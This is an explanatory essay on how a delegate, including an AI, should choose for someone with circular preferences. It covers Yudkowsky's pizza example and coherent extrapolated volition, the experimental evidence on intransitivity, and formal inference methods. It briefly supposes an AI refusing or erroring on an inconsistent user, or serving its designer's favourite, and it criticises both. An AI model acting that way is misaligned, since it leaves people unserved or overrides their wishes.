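# Imposing a designer's own preferences on a person whose preferences are inconsistent

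## The pizza example and the question it raises

A person has inconsistent preferences when no single ranking of the options fits all their choices. This makes it hard for a friend, doctor, legal guardian or AI system to choose on their behalf, because the usual rule of giving people what they prefer no longer picks out one option. Whoever is choosing may be tempted to decide that the person has no preference worth respecting and to substitute their own. The problem belongs mainly to ethics, decision theory and welfare economics, but it also arises in AI design, because people who build a system that acts for others must decide what it does when those others contradict themselves.

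In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, illustrates the difficulty with pizza. The article is on the reference site Arbital, where it is undated; the copy on the forum LessWrong was last edited in August 2023. His example is a person who chooses a slice with onions over one with pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. He considers this realistic because one can choose three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. The person might compare one pair by sweetness and the next by texture.

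In this example, to prefer one option to another means to pick it when those two are on offer. A menu is the set of options on offer at one moment, so the diner has faced three menus of two toppings each. The three choices form a preference cycle, in which the diner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A delegate is anyone, human or AI, who chooses on another person's behalf, which here means whoever fetches the pizza. If the delegate is an AI, its designer is everyone who decides how it chooses: its developers, the people who write its rules, and the people whose judgements train it. A friend who fetches the pizza is both delegate and designer, whereas an AI's choice might reflect the tastes of people the diner will probably never meet.

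Economists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns each option a number, higher for options the person wants more. The numbers mean nothing beyond the choices they reproduce. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay about the same three toppings, the point comes with an example: multiply every number by 9.2 and the result is, for all purposes, the same utility function. No such numbers fit the cycle, and two lines show why:

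- Onions over pineapple, and pineapple over mushrooms, require u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms).
- Mushrooms over onions requires u(mushrooms) > u(onions), which contradicts the first line.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that this should trouble even a diner who doesn't care about numbers. Suppose the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then accept a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and one penny less.

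Losing the penny is a reason to have some consistent ranking, but not any particular one. Three toppings allow six rankings, and any of them would have prevented the loss. The diner's own choices don't settle which ranking to use either, because three of the six reverse only one of the pairwise choices, and each of those three puts a different topping first. A designer who wants a consistent ranking for this diner therefore has to break the tie some other way, and could easily fall back on their own taste.

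### Eight responses to the diner

Yudkowsky does not begin from the mathematics. He asks what would count as helping this person, in the ordinary sense of the word, and lists four responses that seem to him to qualify:

- Put all three toppings in front of the diner at once and serve whichever they pick.
- Find out how much the diner would enjoy each pizza, by measuring the strength of the feeling in the chemistry of the brain, and offer the one they would enjoy most.
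- Leave the toppings to the diner and worry mainly about whether the pizza is poisonous, since the diner certainly prefers pizza without poison.
- Work out what the diner would ask for after learning what a preference reversal is (a switch in which of two options a person favours, depending on how the choice comes up) and hearing that their own preferences run in a circle. If the answer swings wildly with the wording of the explanation, fall back on one of the other responses.

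These methods can give different answers. The diner might pick onions from the menu of three and yet get the most pleasure from pineapple. But each answer depends on some fact about the diner, and a delegate could carry out any of the methods without having a favourite topping.

Yudkowsky finds four other responses less helpful. The delegate could refuse to deal with the diner because the diner's preferences fit no utility function. It could break down and flash an error message. It could serve pepperoni, which would taste best to this diner, even though the diner is a vegetarian. Or it could serve its own favourite, green peppers, even though the diner would prefer any of the other three toppings.

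If the system refuses or breaks down because the diner's preferences are inconsistent, the diner goes hungry. Serving green peppers does provide a meal, but the diner would choose onions, pineapple or mushrooms over them every time. The diner's preferences are inconsistent only among those three toppings. Someone who reasons "this person has no consistent preference, so I may serve mine" is using that inconsistency to justify ignoring a preference that is consistent.

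The reason for the choice is also odd. No fact about the diner explains why the delegate brought green peppers. If the delegate had loved sardines, the diner would have got sardines. Giving a person an option because the delegate or designer favours it can be called substitution, and it does not require selfishness. Elsewhere in the article, Yudkowsky imagines a designer who has an AI give everyone a volcano lair because the designer thinks volcano lairs are neat. He writes that this designer is not being selfish, but is "being a jerk to everyone who doesn't want a volcano lair". The person who brings green peppers may likewise sincerely believe that green peppers are the best topping.

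Yudkowsky gives the green peppers a single line and no argument. He relies on an intuition about what helping is, which most readers will probably share. But a designer who believes that inconsistent preferences can be disregarded has an argument of sorts, and an appeal to intuition does not answer it.

### Extrapolated volition, and what to do when it gives no answer

The pizza case appears in the article as a worry about Yudkowsky's own proposal. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. His example is a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has lemonade but no orange juice. You bring lemonade because you suppose your friend would ask for it if they knew this. In another version, there is orange juice but it is poisonous, and bringing it would hardly count as help because your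 friend doesn't want to be poisoned.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. A very advanced AI would work out what existing people would want under those better conditions, and would act where most of them would predictably agree. The diner's circular preferences seem to be a problem for this plan, since it is hard to see how anyone could extrapolate a coherent wish from them. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave such areas alone. If people agree that they do not want a runaway AI to destroy them to make paperclips, but their preferences about pizza toppings vary endlessly, the AI should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the toppings.

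Yudkowsky describes the aim behind all this as not "being a jerk". He uses this loose phrase to oppose the argument that whatever a designer does originates in the designer, so every choice is equally selfish and one might as well rule the universe. He had already granted part of the premise in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the paper that set out the proposal. There he wrote that the decision to hand decisions over to humanity is still a decision, and that the programmers' choices will make huge differences whether they like it or not. He denied that this makes all designers' choices equally selfish. A designer who picks a procedure for finding out what people want influences the outcome, as does one who writes in a list of personal commandments, but the procedure gives the people affected far more say.

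The 2004 paper also has a word for the diner's condition, *muddle*, which measures self-contradiction. It is one of three quantities that Yudkowsky proposed for judging an extrapolation, and he admitted that they were ad hoc. An example of muddle is that you would not want a banana tomorrow if you got one, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't. *Spread* measures unpredictability, as when you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and the outcome depends on something random or too hard to compute. *Distance* measures how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. If the distance is short, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation, but if it is long, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

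By these measures, the pizza diner has plenty of muddle and no spread. Anyone who knows the cycle can confidently predict each pairwise choice, yet whichever slice the diner holds, they would trade it for another: onions for mushrooms, mushrooms for pineapple, and pineapple for onions. Better prediction might reduce spread, but it doesn't resolve a contradiction that is already known.

When muddle and spread grow too great, the paper's rule is that the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. Yudkowsky wrote this about the volition of humanity as a whole, and about an AI with the power to remake the world based on its answer. Applied literally to one hungry person, the rule would come close to refusing them, which his later article counts among the less helpful responses. A pizza that the diner mildly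 regrets does little harm, so a delegate choosing one has much less reason to stop and wait. The objection to inventing an answer still applies. In the questions and answers at the end of the paper, Yudkowsky calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no". If a procedure for finding out what people want proves inadequate, he thinks it should not be made to produce a result anyway, and "nothing" is a possible answer to the question of what humanity wants.

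How far to rely on the paper is a separate question, because Yudkowsky revised it as he wrote. The core design at first included his rules about how much agreement an AI needs before it acts. Partway through, he moved them to a list of features that people might or might not choose later, but he kept the ban on forcing an answer.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a separate LessWrong wiki entry, he discusses a case closer to the single diner's. He explains that "coherent" means an AI run on one extrapolated human "should only act on the coherent parts", not that a person's extrapolated volition is guaranteed to be coherent. Where the extrapolation could have several different outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". For the diner, this would mean acting on the firm preferences against poison and green peppers, and keeping onions, pineapple and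 mushrooms available.

### Where the designer's favourite stands

Serving green peppers is easy to criticize because the diner ranks them below everything else on offer. A designer's favourite could relate to the diner's preferences in other ways, and the arguments for and against serving it would then be different.

In the green-pepper case, the diner would choose any of the three slices in the cycle over the designer's favourite, so they can object to the meal itself. A designer who appeals to the diner's inconsistency has to explain why inconsistent preferences among those three slices should override a clear preference against the fourth.

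The question is much harder if the designer's favourite is mushrooms and the AI serves mushrooms for that reason, a case that is not in Yudkowsky's article. The diner's position is weaker than with green peppers because mushrooms are part of the cycle. They would have preferred pineapple, but they also prefer onions to pineapple and mushrooms to onions, so they would have preferred another slice whichever of the three the AI served. If the diner has a complaint, it must be about why they got mushrooms. They could have got the same slice through a coin toss or by choosing it from a menu of all three, but they got it because someone else likes mushrooms. Anyone who holds that substitution is wrong in itself has to say whether this is enough to wrong the diner, when any other slice would have been open to the same objection.

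The pepperoni case is different again, because the designer's own tastes need not be involved. Someone who hates pepperoni might still serve it to a vegetarian because they think the diner would enjoy it most. The delegate in the second of Yudkowsky's helpful responses uses the same measure when looking for the slice the diner will most enjoy. Enjoyment seems a reasonable guide for choosing among onions, pineapple and mushrooms, since the example mentions no conviction against any of them. But a delegate who serves pepperoni has decided that the diner's pleasure matters more than the diner's conviction, and the diner never agreed to that ranking. The cycle in the diner's preferences doesn't justify the decision, because a person can have circular preferences among the other toppings and still consistently refuse meat.

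Yudkowsky set a strict limit on this kind of help between people. He argued that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans are unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to every powerful servant. In his view, a genie that warned its owner about a dangerous wish and then granted it because the owner angrily insisted would not have helped, though the pizza example involves no such danger.

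## Whether people really have circular preferences

Yudkowsky calls the pizza diner realistic because, he says, numerous behavioural economics experiments demonstrate exactly this sort of circular preference. Researchers have argued about such experiments for some seventy years. People do sometimes give circular answers, but a person with a consistent ranking may also give them by mistake, after a change of mind, or because they don't much care which option they get. This matters to a delegate, because a person who merely made a mistake has a ranking that the delegate could find out and follow.

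### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

- **A cycle:** the pizza diner's choices among onions, pineapple and mushrooms.
- **A reversal caused by wording or display:** a patient accepts an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive, but refuses it when the doctor says that 10 per cent die.
- **A reversal over time:** someone takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 in 30.
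- **A gap:** a traveller has no preference between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome.

A gap is not an inconsistency, because the traveller has made no conflicting choices. But an experiment that forces people to choose can make a gap look like an inconsistency. If someone compares three options in pairs and tosses a coin each time, they have a one in four chance of producing a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed people the same menus repeatedly, without feedback, to test whether choices become more consistent with practice or already fit a theory that allows for indifference.

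In another well-known pattern, somewhere between a cycle and a reversal caused by wording, a person choosing between two bets takes the one with a good chance of a small prize but puts a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. Suppose they price the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $5. If the prices are accurate, they prefer the riskier bet to $4.50, and $4.50 to the safer bet, yet they chose the safer bet over the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott studied this pattern in 1979. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) cites their work among the important criticisms of the assumption that preferences are never circular.

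That would be a cycle. But the person may look mainly at the prize when setting a price and mainly at the odds when choosing. If so, the conflict comes from asking about the bets in two different ways, and the person might show no cycle when choosing directly between each pair of options (the two bets and $4.50).

### Experiments designed to produce cycles

May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) reports an early experiment in which students chose among marriage partners who differed in three qualities. May argued that utility theory cannot even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations. But *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, lists May's experiment among seven that found no significant violation of transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A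 to C.

Tversky required more than a single circular set of answers, because people often choose differently when they face the same pair again. He counted a person as preferring one option only if they chose it more than half the time. A violation therefore required three such preferences that formed a circle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time.

To produce a circular preference, he started from a rule that can generate one. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' scores differ by more than three points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Suppose three candidates score 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower scores have more experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience,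 but the third to the first because of intelligence.

Tversky built five gambles on the same principle. They ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, and each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers resembled the pattern he was looking for. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

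Six of the eight students had majority choices that formed a circle, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize 75 to 85 per cent of the time when the two gambles were one step apart in the series, but only 15 per cent of the time when they were at opposite ends.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. Tversky kept 15 of the 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to the threshold at which each student seemed to start caring about intellectual ability. About 31 per cent of triples were circular, against the 20 per cent he would have expected from students with transitive preferences and some random variation. The instructions may have raised the share of circular triples because they came close to describing the employer's rule. They told students that intellectual ability would naturally matter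 most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

These experiments show that some people can be led into stable cycles, but not how common such cycles are. Tversky said he wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could be produced, and under what conditions. The results depended heavily on the choice of gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 passed his screening test with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the differences in probability.

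None of the students in the applicant experiment realised that their choices were circular. One who saw the record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but thought the rule behind the choices was reasonable once Tversky explained it.

Yudkowsky attributed the pizza cycle to shifting attention, and the employer's attention also shifts, from experience in one comparison to intelligence in the next. Tversky showed that a cycle can arise without such a shift. Suppose a person compares two options on every quality, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if the advantages are directly proportional to the differences.

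The pizza toppings can illustrate the point with some invented scores:

| Topping | Crunch | Savouriness | Juiciness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pineapple | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mushrooms | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a difference of one point counts as 1, but a difference of two points counts as only 1.5. Onions beat pineapple by one point on crunch and one on savouriness, and lose by two on juiciness. The total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the diner picks onions. By the same calculation, the diner picks pineapple over mushrooms and mushrooms over onions. The diner's preferences are circular even though the diner considers all three qualities every time.

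### How mistakes and changing tastes imitate a cycle

A person with a firm ranking can also produce a cycle by accident. Suppose a diner ranks onions first, pineapple second and mushrooms third, but picks the wrong slice one time in five on each pair, independently of the other pairs. There are two ways for the three answers to form a cycle:

- The diner is right about onions and pineapple, right about pineapple and mushrooms, and wrong about onions and mushrooms: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128.
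- The diner is wrong about the first two pairs and right about the third: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032.

Together they make 0.16, so this diner appears to have circular preferences in 16 per cent of triples. If the error rate *e* is the same on all three pairs, the probability is *e*(1 − *e*). Repeating the questions rules out most of these apparent cycles, because the chance that this diner gives the same circular answers both times is 0.128² + 0.032², or less than 2 per cent.

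Repeating a question also lets researchers estimate the error rate. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) assumes that people's true preferences don't change during a short session, so if someone answers the same question in two ways, at least one answer was a mistake. With an error rate of *e*, the two answers disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is 32 per cent for the diner above. This calculation doesn't assume that the diner's preferences are transitive.

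Changes between sessions are harder to detect. In an example adapted from Birnbaum, a diner choosing pizza toppings makes no mistakes, but on a third of days ranks onions over pineapple over mushrooms, on another third pineapple over mushrooms over onions, and on the rest mushrooms over onions over pineapple. Over many days, the diner picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions, each two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's standard this is a cycle, although the diner's preferences were not circular on any day.

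Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued in *Transitivity of preferences* that much of the evidence for circular preferences could come from people switching between transitive rankings. They modelled choices this way and concluded that the data from many studies designed to produce cycles fit the model.

The test relies on how many of the statements "onions over pineapple", "pineapple over mushrooms" and "mushrooms over onions" can be true together. Any single ranking makes one or two of them true. If a person always chooses by some ranking, even one that changes every day, the frequencies of the three choices must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Someone who followed the cycle every time would have a total of 3.

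The data from Tversky's student with the 15 per cent figure may rule out very little. The student chose the first gamble over the fourth 45 per cent of the time, the fourth over the fifth 85 per cent, and the fifth over the first 85 per cent. As proportions, these add up to 2.15, slightly above the limit of 2, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess.

The student's preferences may still have been intransitive. Birnbaum points out that a person can pass the test while having circular preferences most of the time. Suppose someone follows the cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and an ordinary ranking otherwise. The two cycles largely cancel out in the averages, which can look the same as those of someone who is always consistent. Birnbaum also shows that a person with one fixed ranking can fail the test if they make more mistakes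 on some pairs than on others. Researchers need more than the share of times each option won to tell these people apart.

### Newer tests for true cycles

One approach is to compare whole sets of answers across many repetitions. Birnbaum did this with lotteries from *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018). Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose among them in a circle. For example, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, also with equal probability. If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine.

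In the original experiment, 100 people chose twice between each pair. Birnbaum reanalysed the results to allow for mistakes and estimated that 11 per cent of the preference patterns ran in this direction and about 18 per cent in the opposite one. He then had 22 people answer each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their real preferences had changed during the study. Some people do have circular preferences, and many people's preferences vary, so both sides of the older dispute were partly right.

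Another approach uses the time people take to decide. The working paper *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) starts from the well-supported findings that people make more mistakes and take longer to choose when two options are nearly equally good. If cycles came only from mistakes, they should usually include some slow choices.

The formal test is more demanding than comparing average times. It counts a person as truly preferring x to y only if, for every time limit, they chose x at least as often as y among the choices made within that limit. If every preference in a cycle passes, transitive preferences combined with random error cannot explain the cycle, provided that people take longer to choose between options they value more equally.

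Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing sets of lottery choices, one from 60 people and one from 30. One participant chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials, and the $425 lottery over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent. Yet the same participant chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60 per cent. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so the cycle was real by this test. Another participant's choices also formed a cycle, but the response times did not confirm the preference for one pair, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treated that cycle as inconclusive.

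In the larger data set, the test could determine every preference in an average of 21 per cent of the possible loops of options, and 19 per cent of those loops were circular. In the smaller set, the figures were 54 and 14 per cent. The test confirmed 19 per cent of the cycles that Tversky's standard would have identified in the larger set, and 40 per cent in the smaller. The unconfirmed cycles might be real or might be noise.

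In the most common cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them with a single large one, as Tversky's students had. But the cycles sometimes ran in the opposite direction to the one he found. For example, people repeatedly accepted a little less money for a slightly better chance of winning, then took a much worse chance for a much larger prize and ended up where they had started.

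Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), however, found only a few cycles in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, even though they measured each participant's attitudes and designed choices that should have produced cycles in that person. Their version of prospect theory, a model of risky choice, keeps preferences transitive, and it predicted people's choices better than the theories that allow cycles.

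Yudkowsky is therefore right that people can have circular preferences, but "numerous experiments" overstates how strong the evidence is, because few of the many experiments that recorded cycles ruled out mistakes and changing tastes. The best evidence comes from gambles that researchers chose because they might produce cycles, so it is a poor guide to how often people have circular preferences about pizza or other everyday choices.

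### What a recorded cycle tells a delegate

A delegate who has seen a diner make each of three circular choices only once can't yet tell whether the diner's preferences are really circular. The diner may have a firm ranking and have picked the wrong slice once. In that case the diner does have a favourite topping, and the delegate can try to find it by asking again. If the delegate instead serves their own favourite of the three, and their tastes are unrelated to the diner's, there is only a one in three chance that it is also the diner's favourite.

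If the diner's tastes or attention shifted between choices, asking again and averaging the answers could make matters worse. A diner whose ranking changes from day to day would still appear to have a cycle, however many answers the delegate collected. Finding out what changed would help. If the diner wanted something crunchy yesterday and something juicy today, the delegate has a good reason to bring pineapple today.

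The diner may also have a settled conflict, in which they give the same circular answers every time, without hesitation, and stand by each choice after comparing the toppings on every quality. Whether or not such a cycle can be rational, asking more questions won't reveal a hidden ranking, so the delegate has to choose among the three toppings in some other way. A designer's claim that there is no ranking to respect is true only if the diner is in this position, and three recorded choices aren't enough to show that.

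## What inconsistent preferences still settle

A delegate can still learn a lot from a diner whose preferences really are circular. Economists and voting theorists have several methods for drawing conclusions from choices that no single ranking fits. When applied to the pizza diner, four of these methods all rule out green peppers, but they differ in how much they settle about the other three toppings.

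Some of the methods use choices from larger menus as well as from pairs, so suppose the diner picks pineapple when onions, pineapple and mushrooms are all on offer. Suppose also that the diner never picks green peppers when there is anything else, and that adding green peppers to a menu makes no difference to the choice. That fixes what the diner does with all eleven menus of two or more toppings:

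| Menu | The diner's choice |
|---|---|
| Onions, pineapple | Onions |
| Pineapple, mushrooms | Pineapple |
| Mushrooms, onions | Mushrooms |
| Onions, pineapple, mushrooms | Pineapple |
| Any of these four menus with green peppers added | The same as without them |
| Green peppers and one other topping | The other topping |

The definitions below come from published work. The topping calculations are new applications of them, except where a paper's own example has the same pattern.

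### The top cycle

Elections can produce cycles too. One majority of voters may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even if every voter is consistent. The election then has no Condorcet winner, which *Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness* (2023) defines as an option that a majority prefers to every other. Majority preferences can still narrow the choice to the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it.

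For a single person, one option beats another if the person prefers it. The diner's top cycle consists of onions, pineapple and mushrooms. Each of them beats green peppers, the only topping outside the set, and no smaller set passes the test:

- A single topping fails, because every topping loses to at least one other.
- Two of the three good toppings fail, because one of them loses to the topping left out. Onions and pineapple leave out mushrooms, for instance, and mushrooms beat onions.
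- A set that contains green peppers fails unless it contains everything, because green peppers beat nothing.

If two sets both pass the test, one must contain the other, so they can't give conflicting answers. Otherwise each set would have an option that the other lacked, and those two options would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

*Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules* (Ehlers and Sprumont, 2008) applied the idea to a single decision maker. Its main condition is that someone who selects one option and rejects another from one set of options never selects the second and rejects the first from a different set. If some further conditions hold, that person always selects exactly the top cycle of the available options.

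The pizza diner breaks the main condition by choosing onions over pineapple when offered only those two, then choosing pineapple and rejecting onions from the menu of three. To satisfy the condition, the diner would have to regard all three toppings as equally acceptable when they appear together. The top cycle therefore poorly describes this diner's choices from the larger menu. A delegate can still use it as a guide and choose any topping except green peppers.

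### Unambiguous choice

Economists often treat a choice as evidence of some underlying objective, but Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take guidance from the choices themselves. They rank A above B if the person never chooses B when A is also available, and they call this unambiguous choice. If the person sometimes chooses A and sometimes B when both are available, the two options stay unranked.

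For the diner, the definition gives these results:

- Pineapple ranks above mushrooms, because the diner never takes mushrooms when there is pineapple.
- Mushrooms rank above onions, because the diner never takes onions when there are mushrooms. From the menu of three, the diner takes neither.
- Pineapple and onions are unranked, because onions win when the two are alone and pineapple wins when mushrooms are there as well.
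- All three rank above green peppers.

Pineapple is the only topping with no other topping ranked above it. Except for the green peppers, this is Bernheim and Rangel's first example, with toppings in place of their letters.

The relation isn't transitive. Pineapple is above mushrooms and mushrooms are above onions, but it doesn't follow that pineapple is above onions. If the kitchen has run out of mushrooms, a delegate may serve either of the other two, since neither is an unambiguous improvement on the other.

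Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation never forms a cycle. If it did, onions might rank above pineapple, pineapple above mushrooms, and mushrooms above onions. A diner offered all three couldn't choose pineapple because onions are available, mushrooms because pineapple is available, or onions because mushrooms are available. The diner would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption that people choose something from every menu.

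The proof therefore depends on a menu that contains the whole cycle. With only the three pairs, unambiguous choice reproduces the diner's cycle. Bernheim and Rangel note that every option then has another above it, and nobody can say which would be best from the menu of three. They assume that the evidence covers every finite menu, or that a reliable theory predicts the missing choices.

The delegate needs to know only which topping the diner would pick from all three. Each topping has the same position in the cycle, so whichever one the diner picks becomes the only one with nothing ranked above it. Whether a single choice from a larger menu should carry that much authority is a separate question.

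If the relation has no circles, it also protects against the penny trick. A delegate who trades only for unambiguous improvements will swap onions for mushrooms and mushrooms for pineapple, then stop.

Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for this relation is that it settles as much as possible without ever overruling a choice. A rule overrules a choice when it declares that the person could have picked something better from the menu. If a delegate added that pineapple is better than onions, that would fill the gap in the diner's ranking, but it would also imply that the diner erred every time they took onions over pineapple. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice settles less than theirs.

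This respect for choices has a drawback. In an example loosely based on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but is overwhelmed by a display of thirty and buys none. Bernheim and Rangel accept that either strawberry jam or no jam could reasonably be called best. Similarly, if the sight of all four toppings flustered the pizza diner into grabbing green peppers, no topping would rank above green peppers any longer, because the diner would have chosen them with everything else available. The top cycle would not change, since it ignores the menu of all four toppings.

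### The transitive core

Unlike Bernheim and Rangel, Nishimura (2018) assumes in *The transitive core* that the person has a consistent ranking and that mistakes have distorted it. Economists and philosophers, including Robert Sugden and Johanna Thoma, dispute whether people have such hidden rankings. Nishimura's method uses only choices between pairs of options and accepts a preference only if no comparison with a third option conflicts with it.

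In this method, A ranks at least as high as B if two conditions hold for every option Z:

- If the person likes Z at least as much as A, they also like Z at least as much as B.
- If the person likes B at least as much as Z, they also like A at least as much as Z.

Onions rank above green peppers because both conditions hold. The first holds because only mushrooms beat onions, and mushrooms also beat green peppers. The second holds because green peppers beat nothing. Pineapple and mushrooms rank above green peppers by the same reasoning.

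Every comparison within the cycle fails. The diner prefers pineapple to mushrooms, but onions beat pineapple and don't beat mushrooms, which violates the first condition. In each of the other two pairs, the remaining topping causes the same violation. The transitive core therefore ranks all three above green peppers but doesn't rank them against one another.

Nishimura shows that this is the only method with six properties that seem reasonable for such an inference. One is that a preference outside any cycle should stand. This property alone rules out green peppers, because a topping that never wins can't be part of a cycle. Nishimura illustrates the property with the opposite case, an option that beats all three members of a cycle.

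Two of the other properties explain why the method ranks no topping in the cycle above another. Neutrality requires that the names of the options make no difference, and prudence requires that the method never infer a preference that the choices don't show. Suppose a method inferred from the three pairs that pineapple is better than mushrooms. By neutrality, it must also infer that mushrooms are better than onions and onions better than pineapple, because the diner chose each topping over the next. But an inferred ranking has to be transitive, so mushrooms would have to be at least as good as pineapple, although the diner chose pineapple over mushrooms. That violates prudence, so the pairs alone can't justify favouring any of the three toppings.

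The transitive core can settle much more when the inconsistency is less symmetrical. In another of Nishimura's examples, a person ranks a long list of options consistently, except that they choose the worst over the best. With ten toppings, that one reversal puts all ten in a circle, so the top cycle excludes none of them. The transitive core keeps the order of the middle eight and leaves only the best and the worst unranked.

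The transitive core can even recover a complete ranking from preferences that no ranking fits. Suppose a diner likes cheese but can't taste a difference of 10 grams or less. Pizzas with 42 and 50 grams seem equally good, as do pizzas with 50 and 58, yet the diner prefers 58 grams to 42. Comparing the 50- and 58-gram pizzas with the 42-gram one shows that 58 is better than 50, because the diner prefers 58 to 42 but not 50 to 42. Nishimura proves that the transitive core finds the true order in cases like this, provided that the amounts vary continuously and their range is more than twice the largest difference the diner can't taste.

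### Counting swaps

A delegate who wants a complete ranking can look for the one that comes closest to the diner's choices. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, measure closeness by counting swaps. For each choice, they count how many options on the menu a proposed ranking puts above the one the person took. They weight that count by how often the person faced the menu and made that choice, and add up the results:

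cost of a ranking = sum over all choices of (frequency of the choice × number of available options ranked above it)

The ranking with the lowest score is the best approximation to the person's choices, and that score measures how inconsistent the person is. A person who always follows one ranking scores zero.

Three of the six possible rankings follow the diner's cycle from different starting points. If the three pairs and the menu of three all count equally, the numbers of swaps are:

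| Ranking, best first | Onions chosen over pineapple | Pineapple chosen over mushrooms | Mushrooms chosen over onions | Pineapple chosen from all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple, mushrooms, onions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Onions, pineapple, mushrooms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mushrooms, onions, pineapple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The three rankings that run against the cycle need 2, 3 and 4 swaps, so pineapple, mushrooms, onions is the closest. (The frequencies in the formula add up to one, so each swap counts for a quarter and the best ranking's total is 0.25.) With pairs alone, the three rankings in the table tie at one swap each. Adding the menus with green peppers doesn't change the order and puts green peppers last, since any ranking that places them higher needs extra swaps.

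The result is complete because the method can overrule a choice. It ranks pineapple above onions, so it treats the diner's choice of onions over pineapple as the error.

Which ranking is closest also depends on how often the diner faces each menu. One of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples is the pizza case with unequal frequencies. Suppose 40 per cent of the diner's choices are between onions and pineapple, 40 per cent are between pineapple and mushrooms, and 10 per cent are from each of the other two menus. The ranking in the first row of the table is now at a distance of 0.4 from the diner's choices, because it conflicts with a common one. The ranking onions, pineapple, mushrooms is at a distance of only 0.2 and becomes the closest.

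In that example, the swaps method ranks onions above mushrooms. Unambiguous choice ranks mushrooms above onions because the diner never takes onions when mushrooms are available, and it doesn't matter how often that choice comes up. The diner's dispositions are the same in both cases. Only the frequency of the menus has changed, and the diner may have had no say in that. A pizzeria that keeps running out of mushrooms, or a designer who decides which comparisons to ask about, could change which topping the swaps method ranks first.

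In defense of the method, Apesteguia and Ballester show that it finds a person's true ranking if, for every two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. Several standard theories of random error meet this condition, including those in which a person's valuations fluctuate or they sometimes choose an option by mistake. The guarantee fails if people overlook good options. For example, the method would rank onions too low for a diner who loves them but rarely notices them at the bottom of the menu.

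### Where the methods agree

| Method | What it uses | Verdict on onions, pineapple and mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Pairs | Any of them is acceptable |
| Unambiguous choice | Every menu | Pineapple above mushrooms, mushrooms above onions, pineapple and onions unranked |
| Transitive core | Pairs | No ranking |
| Swaps | Every menu and how often it comes up | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions (with equal weights) |

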